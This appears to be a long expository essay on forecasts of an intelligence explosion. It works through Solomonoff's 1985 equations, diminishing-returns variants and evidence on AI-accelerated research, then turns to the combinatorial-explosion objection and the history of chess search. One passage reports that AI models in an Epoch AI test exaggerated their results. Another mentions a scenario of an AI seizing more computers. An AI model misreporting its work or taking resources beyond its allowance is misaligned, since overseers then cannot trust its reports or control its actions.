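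In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had already published an equation for human population that reaches infinity on a definite date. They argued that people who communicate well can cooperate, so a larger population might become more productive and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes their model as growth proportional to roughly the square of the population. The curve gives 1.9 billion people a century before 13 November 2026, 3.7 billion fifty years before it and 7.4 billion twenty-five years before it. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it becomes infinite on that date.

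Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population fell behind the curve around 2000, and the date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The equation had fitted almost 2,000 years of data but failed about 40 years after its publication. In *1960*, the writer Scott Alexander (2019) traced the failure to the 1960s, when population growth slowed and technical progress no longer produced proportionally more people to do research. He suggested that AI might restore the link by turning money into researchers, as Solomonoff's first equation assumes.

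In a short 1983 essay in *Omni* magazine, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware and, like Good, gave no equations for what would follow.

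### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into seven milestones.

| Milestone | Description | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, where researchers compared work on AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | probably 2 to 25 years after 1985, possibly 1 to 50 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
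| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | a few years after C and D |
| F | Machine capacity close to that of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G | Machine capacity many times that of the community | about 11 years after F |

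Milestone B, a theory of problem solving, was the main bottleneck. Solomonoff used "problem solving" to mean everything people would call creative or insightful if a person did it. The theory had to explain how a machine learns from data and from its own experience, how it invents and tests new concepts, and how it stores information for later use. It also had to show how to do all this on existing or new kinds of computers. He thought too few people were working on such theories, partly because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn good graduate students into industry.

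Solomonoff gave two examples of how far away milestone C was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good heuristics for itself. For milestone D, Solomonoff thought that a machine would have to learn English much as a child does, because the meanings of words shift with their context in too many ways for anyone to program them all.

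The equations cover only the last step, from milestone F to milestone G. Solomonoff's estimate for milestone B spans 49 years, so the date of G depends much more on when somebody finds the theory than on what the equations calculate.

### The two equations

Let *t* be the time in years from the start of the calculation, and let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. At the start *c* = 1, the size of the human community. Let *x* be the amount of computing power a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on machines, scaled so that one year of spending at *R* = 1 and the starting price would buy computing power equal to the human community's.

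The first equation states that the community grows as fast as people buy machines:

dc/dt = R × x

The second states that the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers:

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The left side is the proportional growth rate of *x*. Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years, the rate he took from recent experience. This gives *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. The halving time is then 4/*c* years, so when machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years.

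To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A × c × x and divide it by the first. The *x* cancels, leaving:

dx/dc = (A/R) × c

Adding up this change from the starting point, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives:

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Putting this into the first equation produces Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start, c² − 1 is zero and the community grows at the rate *R*. Any positive *R* pushes *c* above 1, after which the squared term adds to the growth. Once *c* is large, only the squared term matters, and the remaining time before *c* becomes infinite is about 2/(A × c), or 11.5/*c* years. A community ten times its original size has a little over a year left, and one twenty times as large as it was at the start has about seven months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

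Solomonoff's model reaches infinity in a finite time because it multiplies two effects. More researchers make each dollar buy more computing, and the computing that people buy adds to the number of researchers. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, because every doubling takes equally long.

The times to infinity that Solomonoff published for three rates of spending are all slightly too long. The table compares them with the exact solution of his equation. The dollar amounts assume, as in his worked example, that machines equal to the human community cost $100 million at the start.

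| R | Spending per year | Solomonoff's time, years | Exact time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The errors are all between 0.10 and 0.13 years, too small to make a practical difference. They would fit a computer calculation that moved forward in small steps, although Solomonoff did not explain his method.

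Spending a tenth as much adds only about ten years. At very low spending, each further tenfold cut adds close to 13.3 years, the time the price of computing takes to fall tenfold when it halves every four years. In this model, a poor laboratory waits until computing is cheap enough and then follows nearly the same path as a rich one.

### From 2025 to infinity

In his worked example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million after 40 years, so he started the equations in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, *R* is 0.1 and the infinity point comes 11 years later, in about 2036. The table shows the exact solution from the beginning of 2025.

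| Date | Community, c | Computing per dollar, x | Halving time of price | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 11 years |
| April 2030 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years | 5.7 years |
| November 2034 | 10 | 87 | 5 months | 14 months |
| November 2035 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| December 2035 | 1,000 | 870,000 | 1.5 days | 4 days |

The machines' contribution to research makes little difference at first. If the price simply kept halving every four years, *c* would reach 2 after 5.8 years, compared with 5.3 in Solomonoff's model. But it would take almost 30 years to reach 100, instead of 10.9.

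Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weak part of the model was its assumption that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, which was his milestone G.

That claim is less cautious than it sounds, because its hundredfold figure depends on the equations holding until six weeks before the infinity point. In his model, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, then grows tenfold again in the next 12 and a half months. By then a machine with the power of a brain would cost $1.15, nearly nine million times less than in 1985. Solomonoff could foresee technologies that would provide several factors of ten, but this fall in cost requires almost seven.

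The example also leaves the starting point unclear. Solomonoff wrote that the $100 million "would put us at *t* = 0". If he meant that somebody had already bought the ten thousand machines, people and machines together would make *c* equal to 2 at the start, and the model would reach infinity after 8.4 years, in 2033.

In either case the equations assume that a machine of milestone E exists by 2025 and that people can copy its program for almost nothing. If the program had existed in 2000, ten thousand machines would have cost $7.4 billion at his prices. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would bring infinity in 2032, only four years earlier, while spending a billion dollars a year would bring it in 2010. His ten-year gap between milestones E and F is therefore not fixed. Had milestone E come in 1995, ten thousand machines would still have cost about three billion dollars in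 2005, so reaching F that year would have required far more money than the example allows.

Solomonoff suggested that a scientific community a hundred times as large might present people with as much in a single year as the previous hundred years had brought. The developments of that century included relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and large computers. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology to people, and thought it would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could understand.

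### The two afterthoughts

Solomonoff added two corrections after it was too late to change the paper. The first was that brain-equivalent hardware might cost 3 to 10 times his guess. That alone would move the infinity point to between 2042 and 2049.

The second correction works in the other direction. Solomonoff now thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community by at least as large a factor, and probably by much more. Two scientists who work separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate well produce far more. Even then, they communicate mostly in words, which carry little information and reveal little of how each one thinks. Solomonoff preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room, because the parts of one large machine could share everything in complete detail.

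If both factors are ten, they cancel and the date stays at 2036. If the hardware costs ten times as much but matching the community takes only a hundredth of the machinery, the price would have been $10 billion in 1985. It would fall to $100 million in 2011, and infinity would come in about 2022. Solomonoff offered no measurements for the second factor. Large computers do move information between their parts much faster than people talk, but he did not show that poor communication was what held computer scientists back.

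The second afterthought also changes what the model is about. In the equations, every machine has the same ability and only the number of machines grows. Yudkowsky distinguishes a general speed-up of this kind from an intelligence explosion, in which machines become smarter and design still smarter ones. He cites a 1998 model by Hanson in which people can turn computers into skilled labour, as in Solomonoff's first equation, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. He also quotes a 2010 review by Sandberg, who found a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff's equations do not model one either, although his afterthought points towards the idea.

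### When research becomes harder

The second equation assumes that ten times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, however much progress they have already made. A more general version allows for diminishing returns:

d(ln x)/dt = A × c^p × x^(−b)

The exponent *p* measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *p* = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if *p* = 0.5. The exponent *b* measures how much harder progress becomes as computing gets cheaper. If *b* = 0.2, a tenfold improvement in computing leaves each researcher about 37 per cent less productive. Solomonoff's version has *p* = 1 and *b* = 0.

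Dividing this equation by dc/dt = R × x, as before, shows that x^(1+b) eventually grows in proportion to c^(1+p). The growth of the community then follows:

dc/dt is proportional to c^((1+p)/(1+b))

The community reaches infinity in a finite time only if the exponent is greater than 1, which means *p* must exceed *b*. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and slower than exponential if *b* is larger. The next table uses *p* = 1 and *R* = 0.1.

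| b | Years to a hundredfold community | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 147 |
| 1 | 36 | never |
| 2 | 81 | never |

Raising *b* from 0.9 to 1 removes the infinity but delays hundredfold growth by only about four years. How soon growth becomes large enough to change the world therefore matters much more than whether it becomes infinite.

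Research on chips provides a rough value for *b*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Solomonoff's second equation would have predicted improvement 18 times as fast. The actual rate stayed about the same, so his assumption of constant productivity was wrong for the industry he was modelling.

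But with those extra researchers, the industry doubled density every two years for a little over four decades, multiplying it about two million times. For the rate of progress to stay constant, 18^p must equal 2,000,000^b, so *b* is only about a fifth of *p*. With *p* = 1, infinity comes after 14.6 years instead of 11, so this severe fall in productivity is not enough by itself to prevent the explosion.

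The calculation makes Solomonoff's model look better than it should in two ways. First, it uses density rather than price, and the price of general-purpose processors almost stopped falling after 2015, which suggests that *b* has since become larger. Second, past researchers also had growing budgets for equipment and experiments, so the comparison does not show what extra researchers could do without growing budgets.

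Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which performance grows only with the logarithm of computing power. In Solomonoff's model, this means replacing *c* in the second equation with 1 + ln *c*. A community ten times as large then makes progress 3.3 times as fast, and one a hundred times as large 5.6 times as fast. There is no longer an infinity point, but the community still grows a hundredfold in about 15 years, partly because the model includes the assumption that human researchers alone keep the price falling. Yudkowsky's pessimistic case rejects that assumption too.

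### Factories, experiments and programs

Even very productive researchers have to wait for factories, which take about three months to make a batch of advanced chips. In Solomonoff's example, the price of computing is halving every three months by the time the community is 16 times its original size, almost nine months before the infinity point. After that, engineers would have to finish each new generation before the factory had finished making the last. Building a new factory takes years, so the model probably fails well before the halving time gets that short.

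*The Coming Technological Singularity* raises the related possibility that hardware improvement would level off if people could not automate the increasingly complicated design work. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway growth. In Solomonoff's terms, the machines would be cheap but would add nothing to *c*.

A machine that improves its own program can avoid some of these delays. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI rewrites its software or takes over more existing computers without first building chip factories. Most recent work on feedback in AI research is about better programs, so it resembles Solomonoff's equations in form but relies on a different source of progress. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

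The disagreement in 2026 is largely about the value of *p*. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double in speed if researchers worked about five times as fast, which corresponds to *p* = 0.43. The AI company Anthropic had estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain about ten times what it observed, or roughly 40 times by Redwood's reckoning, which corresponds to *p* = 0.19. If *b* is 0.2, Redwood's figure leads to infinity after about 40 years and Anthropic's never does. This is only an illustration, because *b* comes from chips and *p* from AI research. The estimates also concern making workers faster, which is probably more useful than increasing their number by the same factor.

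Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a stricter argument about bottlenecks. If half of the work is not coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, faster coding can at most double the output. A similar ceiling in Solomonoff's model would keep the halving time at or above two years. There would be no infinity point, and hundredfold growth would take 18.5 years instead of 10.9. The ceiling applies only while machines cannot do the other half of the work.

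Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. METR credited much of the gain to AI, ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause, and found that no shortage of computing power or data was holding progress back. This is evidence against a tight bottleneck at the current speed, but one could still appear later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

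Solomonoff's equations start with machines that can replace computer scientists, and in 2026 AI was doing a large part of that work without replacing them. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, but did none of it fully autonomously (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The estimate is based on Claude models' ratings of about 15,000 tasks (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a harder test by Epoch AI, in which two models, each given 3,000 hours of processor time, had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The better one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and both exaggerated their results. Newer models that had probably seen the human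 method during training did better but still fell short of it.

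## The objection that exponential growth defeats faster machines

A large increase in computing power may bring only a small gain to programs that search. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a machine a million times as fast gets only a few steps further in the same time. Critics had made this argument since about 1960. It challenges the assumption, shared by Moravec and Solomonoff, that much more computing power would be a large gain for AI. It is also the most general case against raw power, because it does not depend on estimates of the brain or forecasts of prices.

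### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Suppose a program has a choice of *b* moves at every ply, so that it examines b^d positions to look *d* plies ahead. A machine *S* times as fast can examine *S* times as many positions in the same time, which gives:

extra plies = log S ÷ log b

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. With *b* = 35 and *S* = 1,000,000, the formula gives 3.9 extra plies, so a program that looked four plies ahead could now look nearly eight.

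Good pruning doubles the extra depth a faster machine can search. Suppose a program has found that one move guarantees a score of 5, then finds a reply to a second move that would hold its score to 4. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can ignore the other replies to it. This method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the score the program can guarantee. If the program examines the best moves first, the number of positions it must search falls to roughly the square root of the total, as if each player had six moves instead of 35.

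| Speed-up | Extra plies, 35 branches | Extra plies, 6 branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 1 trillion | 7.8 | 15.4 |

Search depth therefore grows at a steady rate as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every 1.5 years, a chess program on a fixed budget can search one ply deeper every 7.7 years without pruning, or every 3.9 years with the best possible pruning.

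The formula does not apply to work that grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Moravec based his vision calculation on operations that a program repeats for every pixel. A machine a million times as fast could process a million times as many pixels in the same time. The objection is therefore much weaker against his figures for vision than against hopes for chess or theorem proving.

### Bremermann's limit

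In 1960 the MIT mathematician Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that a blind search will eventually solve any problem if the program can recognise a correct answer. But he estimated that searching every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move in checkers and about 10^120 in chess. He argued that even a parallel computer made from all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search chess.

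Two years later Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, used physics to calculate a limit for any computer. A machine has to represent its bits physically, for example as levels of energy. By Einstein's equation, the energy available in a mass *m* is at most mc². By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the less time a machine has to tell two energy levels apart, the wider the gap between them must be. Dividing the total energy by Planck's constant, *h*, gives the greatest possible rate. For one gram, in units of centimetres, grams and seconds:

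mc² ÷ h = (9 × 10^20) ÷ (6.6 × 10^-27) = 1.4 × 10^47 bits a second

Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram and called it a conjecture. According to *Transcomputational Problems*, a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. Searching the 10^120 chess sequences at one bit each would take 10^27 such computers. The number of possible pictures is even larger, since a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10^3,000 possible patterns.

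Bremermann concluded that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity". He wanted refinements and tricks instead, although he also wrote that faster computers would be a great help.

His limit was no obstacle to Moravec's plans. Moravec wanted about 40 × 10^12 bits a second for a whole brain, and a single gram could in principle process 5 × 10^33 times as many. The limit also rules out only particular methods of solving a problem. Alpha-beta pruning at its best would cut 10^120 sequences of moves to about 10^60, which the Earth-sized computer could manage but no real machine could. *Transcomputational Problems* gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Brute force is hopeless even for numbers of modest size, but much better methods exist.

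Minsky and Bremermann both considered avoiding exhaustive search by adjusting a trial solution a little at a time and keeping the changes that help. Minsky noted that the work of choosing a direction grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But he found that in hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one, so the program wanders. Bremermann tested the approach with simulated evolution, and his programs got stuck before reaching the answer. To go further, they had to change several variables at once, and the number of combinations exploded again. Combining the results of several runs worked on problems with up to four variables but failed with eight. The approach can succeed on other problems, since today's neural networks learn by making small adjustments to billions of variables.

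### The Lighthill report

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) took up the same objection when British AI researchers were asking for more money and better machines, including a PDP-10 for the group at Edinburgh. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. After two months of reading and correspondence, he singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

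Lighthill applied the argument to stored knowledge as well as to games. A program with many facts has to work out which of them to use together, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of facts. Ten facts form about a thousand groups, and thirty form about a billion. A machine a million times as fast that tried every group could therefore handle only 20 more facts in the same time.

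Lighthill reported that specialists in theorem proving blamed the combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also discussed Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. A large computer was barely powerful enough for a slow conversation on this tiny subject, and Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent the same methods from covering a much wider one. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report.

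The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He thought nobody could yet say whether heuristics would be enough for a very large store of knowledge. McCarthy agreed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the problem had been familiar from the beginning, but conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

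These are good answers to the charge that the field had overlooked the problem. They do not support the case for raw power, because Sutherland and McCarthy both relied on heuristics to control the explosion. They agreed with Lighthill that faster machines alone would not overcome it.

### NP-completeness

Lighthill had no proof that better methods did not exist. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, seemed to come closer to providing a proof. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* describes Alan Cobham's 1965 argument that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others. The resources needed to compute the harder ones grow exponentially with the size of the input.

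A problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, such as the square or the cube. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin identified the first NP-complete problems in the early 1970s. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them or proved that none exists.

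The travelling salesman problem asks whether a round trip through a set of cities can be shorter than a given length. Fourteen cities allow 3.1 billion different round trips, which a computer checking a million a second would need 52 minutes to search. Nineteen cities allow 3.2 million billion, and a computer a million times as fast would need 53 minutes. The millionfold speed-up therefore adds only five cities to what can be searched in about the same time. Wayne (2001), in *NP-Completeness*, imagines giving every electron in the universe the power of a supercomputer, and concludes that they still could not finish a search of this kind in the life of the universe.

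A better method stores the shortest route through each subset of the cities and builds longer routes from these. For 19 cities it takes roughly 190 million steps, or about three minutes on the slower computer at a million steps a second. However, it has to store about ten million lengths, far more than the 262,144 words a PDP-10 could address. The work still grows exponentially, but with this method a millionfold speed-up lets the computer handle about 18 more cities instead of five.

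AI researchers used these results to decide what kinds of reasoning to attempt. If they showed that a task was at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, they had good reason to stop looking for a method that was fast, complete and exact in every case. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque compared two small languages for describing concepts, such as a person whose children are all doctors. In the simpler language, a program can quickly check whether one description covers everything another does. Adding a single construct makes this check as hard as an NP-complete problem. A designer might therefore gain more by restricting the language than by buying a faster computer.

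### Newell and Simon's lecture

Newell and Simon made the exponential growth of search central to their account of intelligence in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, which appeared in print two months before Moravec dated his essay. They argued that a program solves a problem by generating possible solutions and testing them. Because its resources are limited, it has to choose carefully what to generate next. In their view, the task of intelligence is to prevent this exponential growth, and a program that has to search a great deal probably knows too little about its problem.

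They compared chess programs, some of which searched a million branches or more, with the strongest grandmasters, who seldom explored more than a hundred. They also described the puzzle of covering a chessboard with tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares. The board is missing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares for 31 tiles. A program could try every arrangement and eventually find that none works. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The task is impossible because every tile covers one square of each colour.

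Noticing the colours helps more here than a much faster computer would. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nobody knew how to make a program discover such an idea. They suggested that finding a better description of a problem might be another kind of search, in which case extra speed could still help.

In their lecture, they also gave hardware more credit than this account of intelligence suggests. They attributed part of people's superiority at perception to the parallel processing built into the eye and ear, which is close to Moravec's view of vision. They wrote that no theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but they thought the modest results so far made that approach much less promising than it had once seemed.

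### Typical cases and good enough answers

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases of a problem, which may be rare in practice. Wayne calls a method inefficient if it takes exponential time on some inputs, but mentions a notable exception, the simplex method, which is a standard way of allocating limited resources. It can take exponential time on specially constructed cases but is usually fast on real ones. Newell and Simon said that for most real-life problems, researchers could learn how hard the typical cases were only by experiment.

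The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases of a basic logic problem take exponential time, as John D. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, but whether P equals NP is still open. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in any computer's memory.

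A program can also look for a good answer instead of the best one. A salesman visiting 19 cities can always travel to the nearest unvisited city, which takes only 171 distance comparisons. The route will usually be longer than the shortest one but still usable. Moravec accepted the same compromise when he recommended designing in stages. Staging also increases the benefit of extra speed. If a design has four equal stages and 35 choices at each step, a millionfold speed-up adds almost four steps to every stage, or about 15 in total.

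Exponential growth limits human search too. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated, and could examine a chess position with each one, it could search 12 plies in an hour without pruning. Human intelligence must therefore depend on something other than exhaustive search, and a machine of similar power might use the same shortcuts. Exponential growth does not show that such a machine would have too little computing power for intelligence. But it is a strong reason to doubt that power is sufficient, because people or a learning process must supply the shortcuts. Whether faster machines would help researchers find them sooner remains an open question.

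Even a few extra plies may help a chess player a great deal, because the player only has to see slightly more than the opponent, not solve the game. McCarthy observed that when a chess program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine a line of play rather than misjudged a final position. He took this as a reason to select lines more carefully, but a faster machine can also examine some of the lines that a slower one has to leave out. Later measurements showed that searching deeper made chess programs much stronger.

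## How search speed raised the strength of chess programs

Chess offered the best test of raw power before 1988, because programs played in tournaments and earned ratings on the same scale as people. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score just under 76 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. The average tournament player is rated about 1500. In the United States, experts start at 2000 and masters at 2200.

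### How a program picks a move

A chess program searches a tree of moves and replies to a chosen depth, scores the final positions and passes the scores back up the tree, as in the three-move example given earlier. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) calls the part that does the scoring the evaluation function. It mainly compares the pieces each side has left and adds smaller amounts for features such as a safe king or control of the centre.

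Stopping a search at a fixed depth can produce absurd play. If an eight-ply search ends just after the program has taken a knight for a pawn, the position looks excellent, even if the opponent can take a knight back on the ninth. Most programs therefore follow captures at the end of a line until the position is quiet. They also keep a table of positions they have already searched, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

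### Alpha-beta pruning and the cost of a ply

The small game tree described earlier shows how alpha-beta pruning saves work. The program can play A, B or C. The replies to A lead to scores of 4, 7 and 2, those to B to 5, 6 and 5, and those to C to 9, 1 and 8. If the program examines B first, it finds that B guarantees a 5. It then examines A, where the first reply leads to a 4. A is already worse than B, so the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C leads to a 9, so C could still be better than B, but the second leads to a 1, and the program skips the third. It chooses B, as it would after a full search, but scores six positions instead of nine.

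The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had taken A, B and C in turn, it would have scored eight positions. With B first and the opponent's best reply to C before the others, it would have needed only five. That is the minimum according to a formula in Marsland (1991), *Computer Chess and Search*. With *W* moves in every position and a depth of *D* plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is:

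W^(D/2, rounded up) + W^(D/2, rounded down) − 1

The table applies the formula to chess, with 35 moves in each position.

| Depth in plies | Final positions without pruning | Final positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 5 | 53 million | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 9 | 79 trillion | 54 million |

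Every two plies multiply the minimum by about 35, so each ply multiplies it by 5.9 on average. No program orders its moves perfectly, which adds work, but the table of stored positions saves some of the work included in the formula. In practice the factor was between five and six. Hsu and colleagues give a factor of six. James Gillogly of Carnegie Mellon University found that his program had to run 25 times as fast to search two more plies, or a factor of five per ply.

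### Full-width and selective search

In 1950 Claude Shannon described two ways for a program to search a game of chess. His type A strategy, also called brute-force or full-width search, examines every legal move. His type B strategy examines only the moves that look promising and follows them further. Type B is closer to how people play, and most early programmers preferred it, but it can discard the best move.

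Gillogly wrote a full-width program in 1970 to find out how well chess could be played with almost no judgement. The program, which he described in *The technology chess program* in 1972, evaluated positions by counting only the pieces, and used a little positional analysis to choose between moves that scored equally. Gillogly proposed it as a benchmark that would improve as computers did, so that designers of more sophisticated programs could test whether the sophistication helped. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Tech*, the basic idea came largely from Newell. A few years later, Newell argued in his Turing Award lecture that intelligence lies in avoiding search.

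The benchmark came second in the North American computer championships of 1971 and 1972, so most of the selective programs of the time were no better than a simple program that looked at every move. It was still a weak player by human standards. Gillogly (1981), in *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, put it in class D (ratings of 1200 to 1399).

### From Chess 4.5 to ChipTest

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had the strongest American chess program of the early 1970s, which searched selectively. In 1973 they replaced it with a full-width program, Chess 4.0 (Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*). Its successor, Chess 4.5, was an early test of what faster hardware could do. In July 1976 the version that had played in the 1975 computer championship entered a human tournament in California, running on a more powerful Control Data computer. It won all five games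 against opponents rated between 1693 and 1784. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that the result surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone, because they had thought the program was a class C player, rated below 1600.

In February 1977 Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong class A players. It ran on a Cyber 176, which Moravec described as about 20 times as fast as the computers previously used for chess. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much computation, that speedup allows a search about 1.8 plies deeper. Less than two months later the program lost to David Levy, an International Master who had bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him by 1978.

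A later version, Chess 4.6, beat the grandmaster Michael Stean at speed chess in September 1977, taking about seven seconds a move. It took closer to 100 seconds in tournaments, so it was searching about one and a half plies less deeply against Stean. The faster pace evidently weakened Stean's play more than the program's. One game is weak evidence, but Frey thought full-width programs were generally stronger relative to people at speed chess than at the normal pace.

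At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a computer that could only play chess. In December 1978 Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second and beat Chess 4.7, which examined 3,600. By 1980 Belle had special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions and reached 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Other accounts give speeds from 110,000 (*Question about Program called Belle*) to 180,000 (*a short history of computer chess*), a difference of less than a third of a ply in search depth. Belle won the world computer championship in 1980 and became a US master in 1983.

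Moravec had argued in 1976 that a computer's parts could do far more work if engineers rewired them for a single task, and Belle is a good example. It cost about $17,000 and was more than 40 times as fast at chess as Chess 4.7 had been on one of the largest scientific computers of the day. But its circuits were no use for vision or anything else, so Belle's speed is little help in estimating when general-purpose machines would be fast enough for machine intelligence.

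Cray Blitz used a general-purpose supercomputer instead. Robert Hyatt and his colleagues had originally made its search selective, but Marsland reports that the time saved was often not worth the risk. A faster Cray let them search every move and still keep much of the program's time-consuming chess knowledge. Cray Blitz won the world championship in 1983 and again in 1986, when it examined 100,000 positions a second and beat HiTech, another special-purpose machine, in the last round.

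ChipTest began in 1985, when Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, designed a single-chip move generator. He and three other students built the rest from parts worth no more than $1,000. By 1987 the machine examined 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, at least four times as many as Cray Blitz, and it won every game at that year's North American championship. It also gained an advantage by searching further wherever one side had only a single good reply, a method Hsu had devised after the machine's mediocre debut in 1986. Hsu and colleagues wrote that the championship victory ended "the reign of pure brute force".

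The next table gives estimates of how deep each machine could search in three minutes, about the average time for a tournament move. The estimates are based on the formula for perfect pruning and leave out the extra search of captures. The table includes Deep Thought, the successor to ChipTest, because Deep Thought had a well-established rating.

| Program | Positions a second | Estimated full plies | US rating |
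|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3,600 | 6 | passed 2000 in 1979 |
| Belle, 1978 | 5,000 | 6 | – |
| Belle, 1980 to 1983 | 160,000 | 8 | passed 2200 in 1983 |
| Cray Blitz, 1986 | 100,000 | 8 | – |
| ChipTest, 1987 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 9 | – |
| Deep Thought, 1988 to 1990 | 750,000 | 10 | 2552 |

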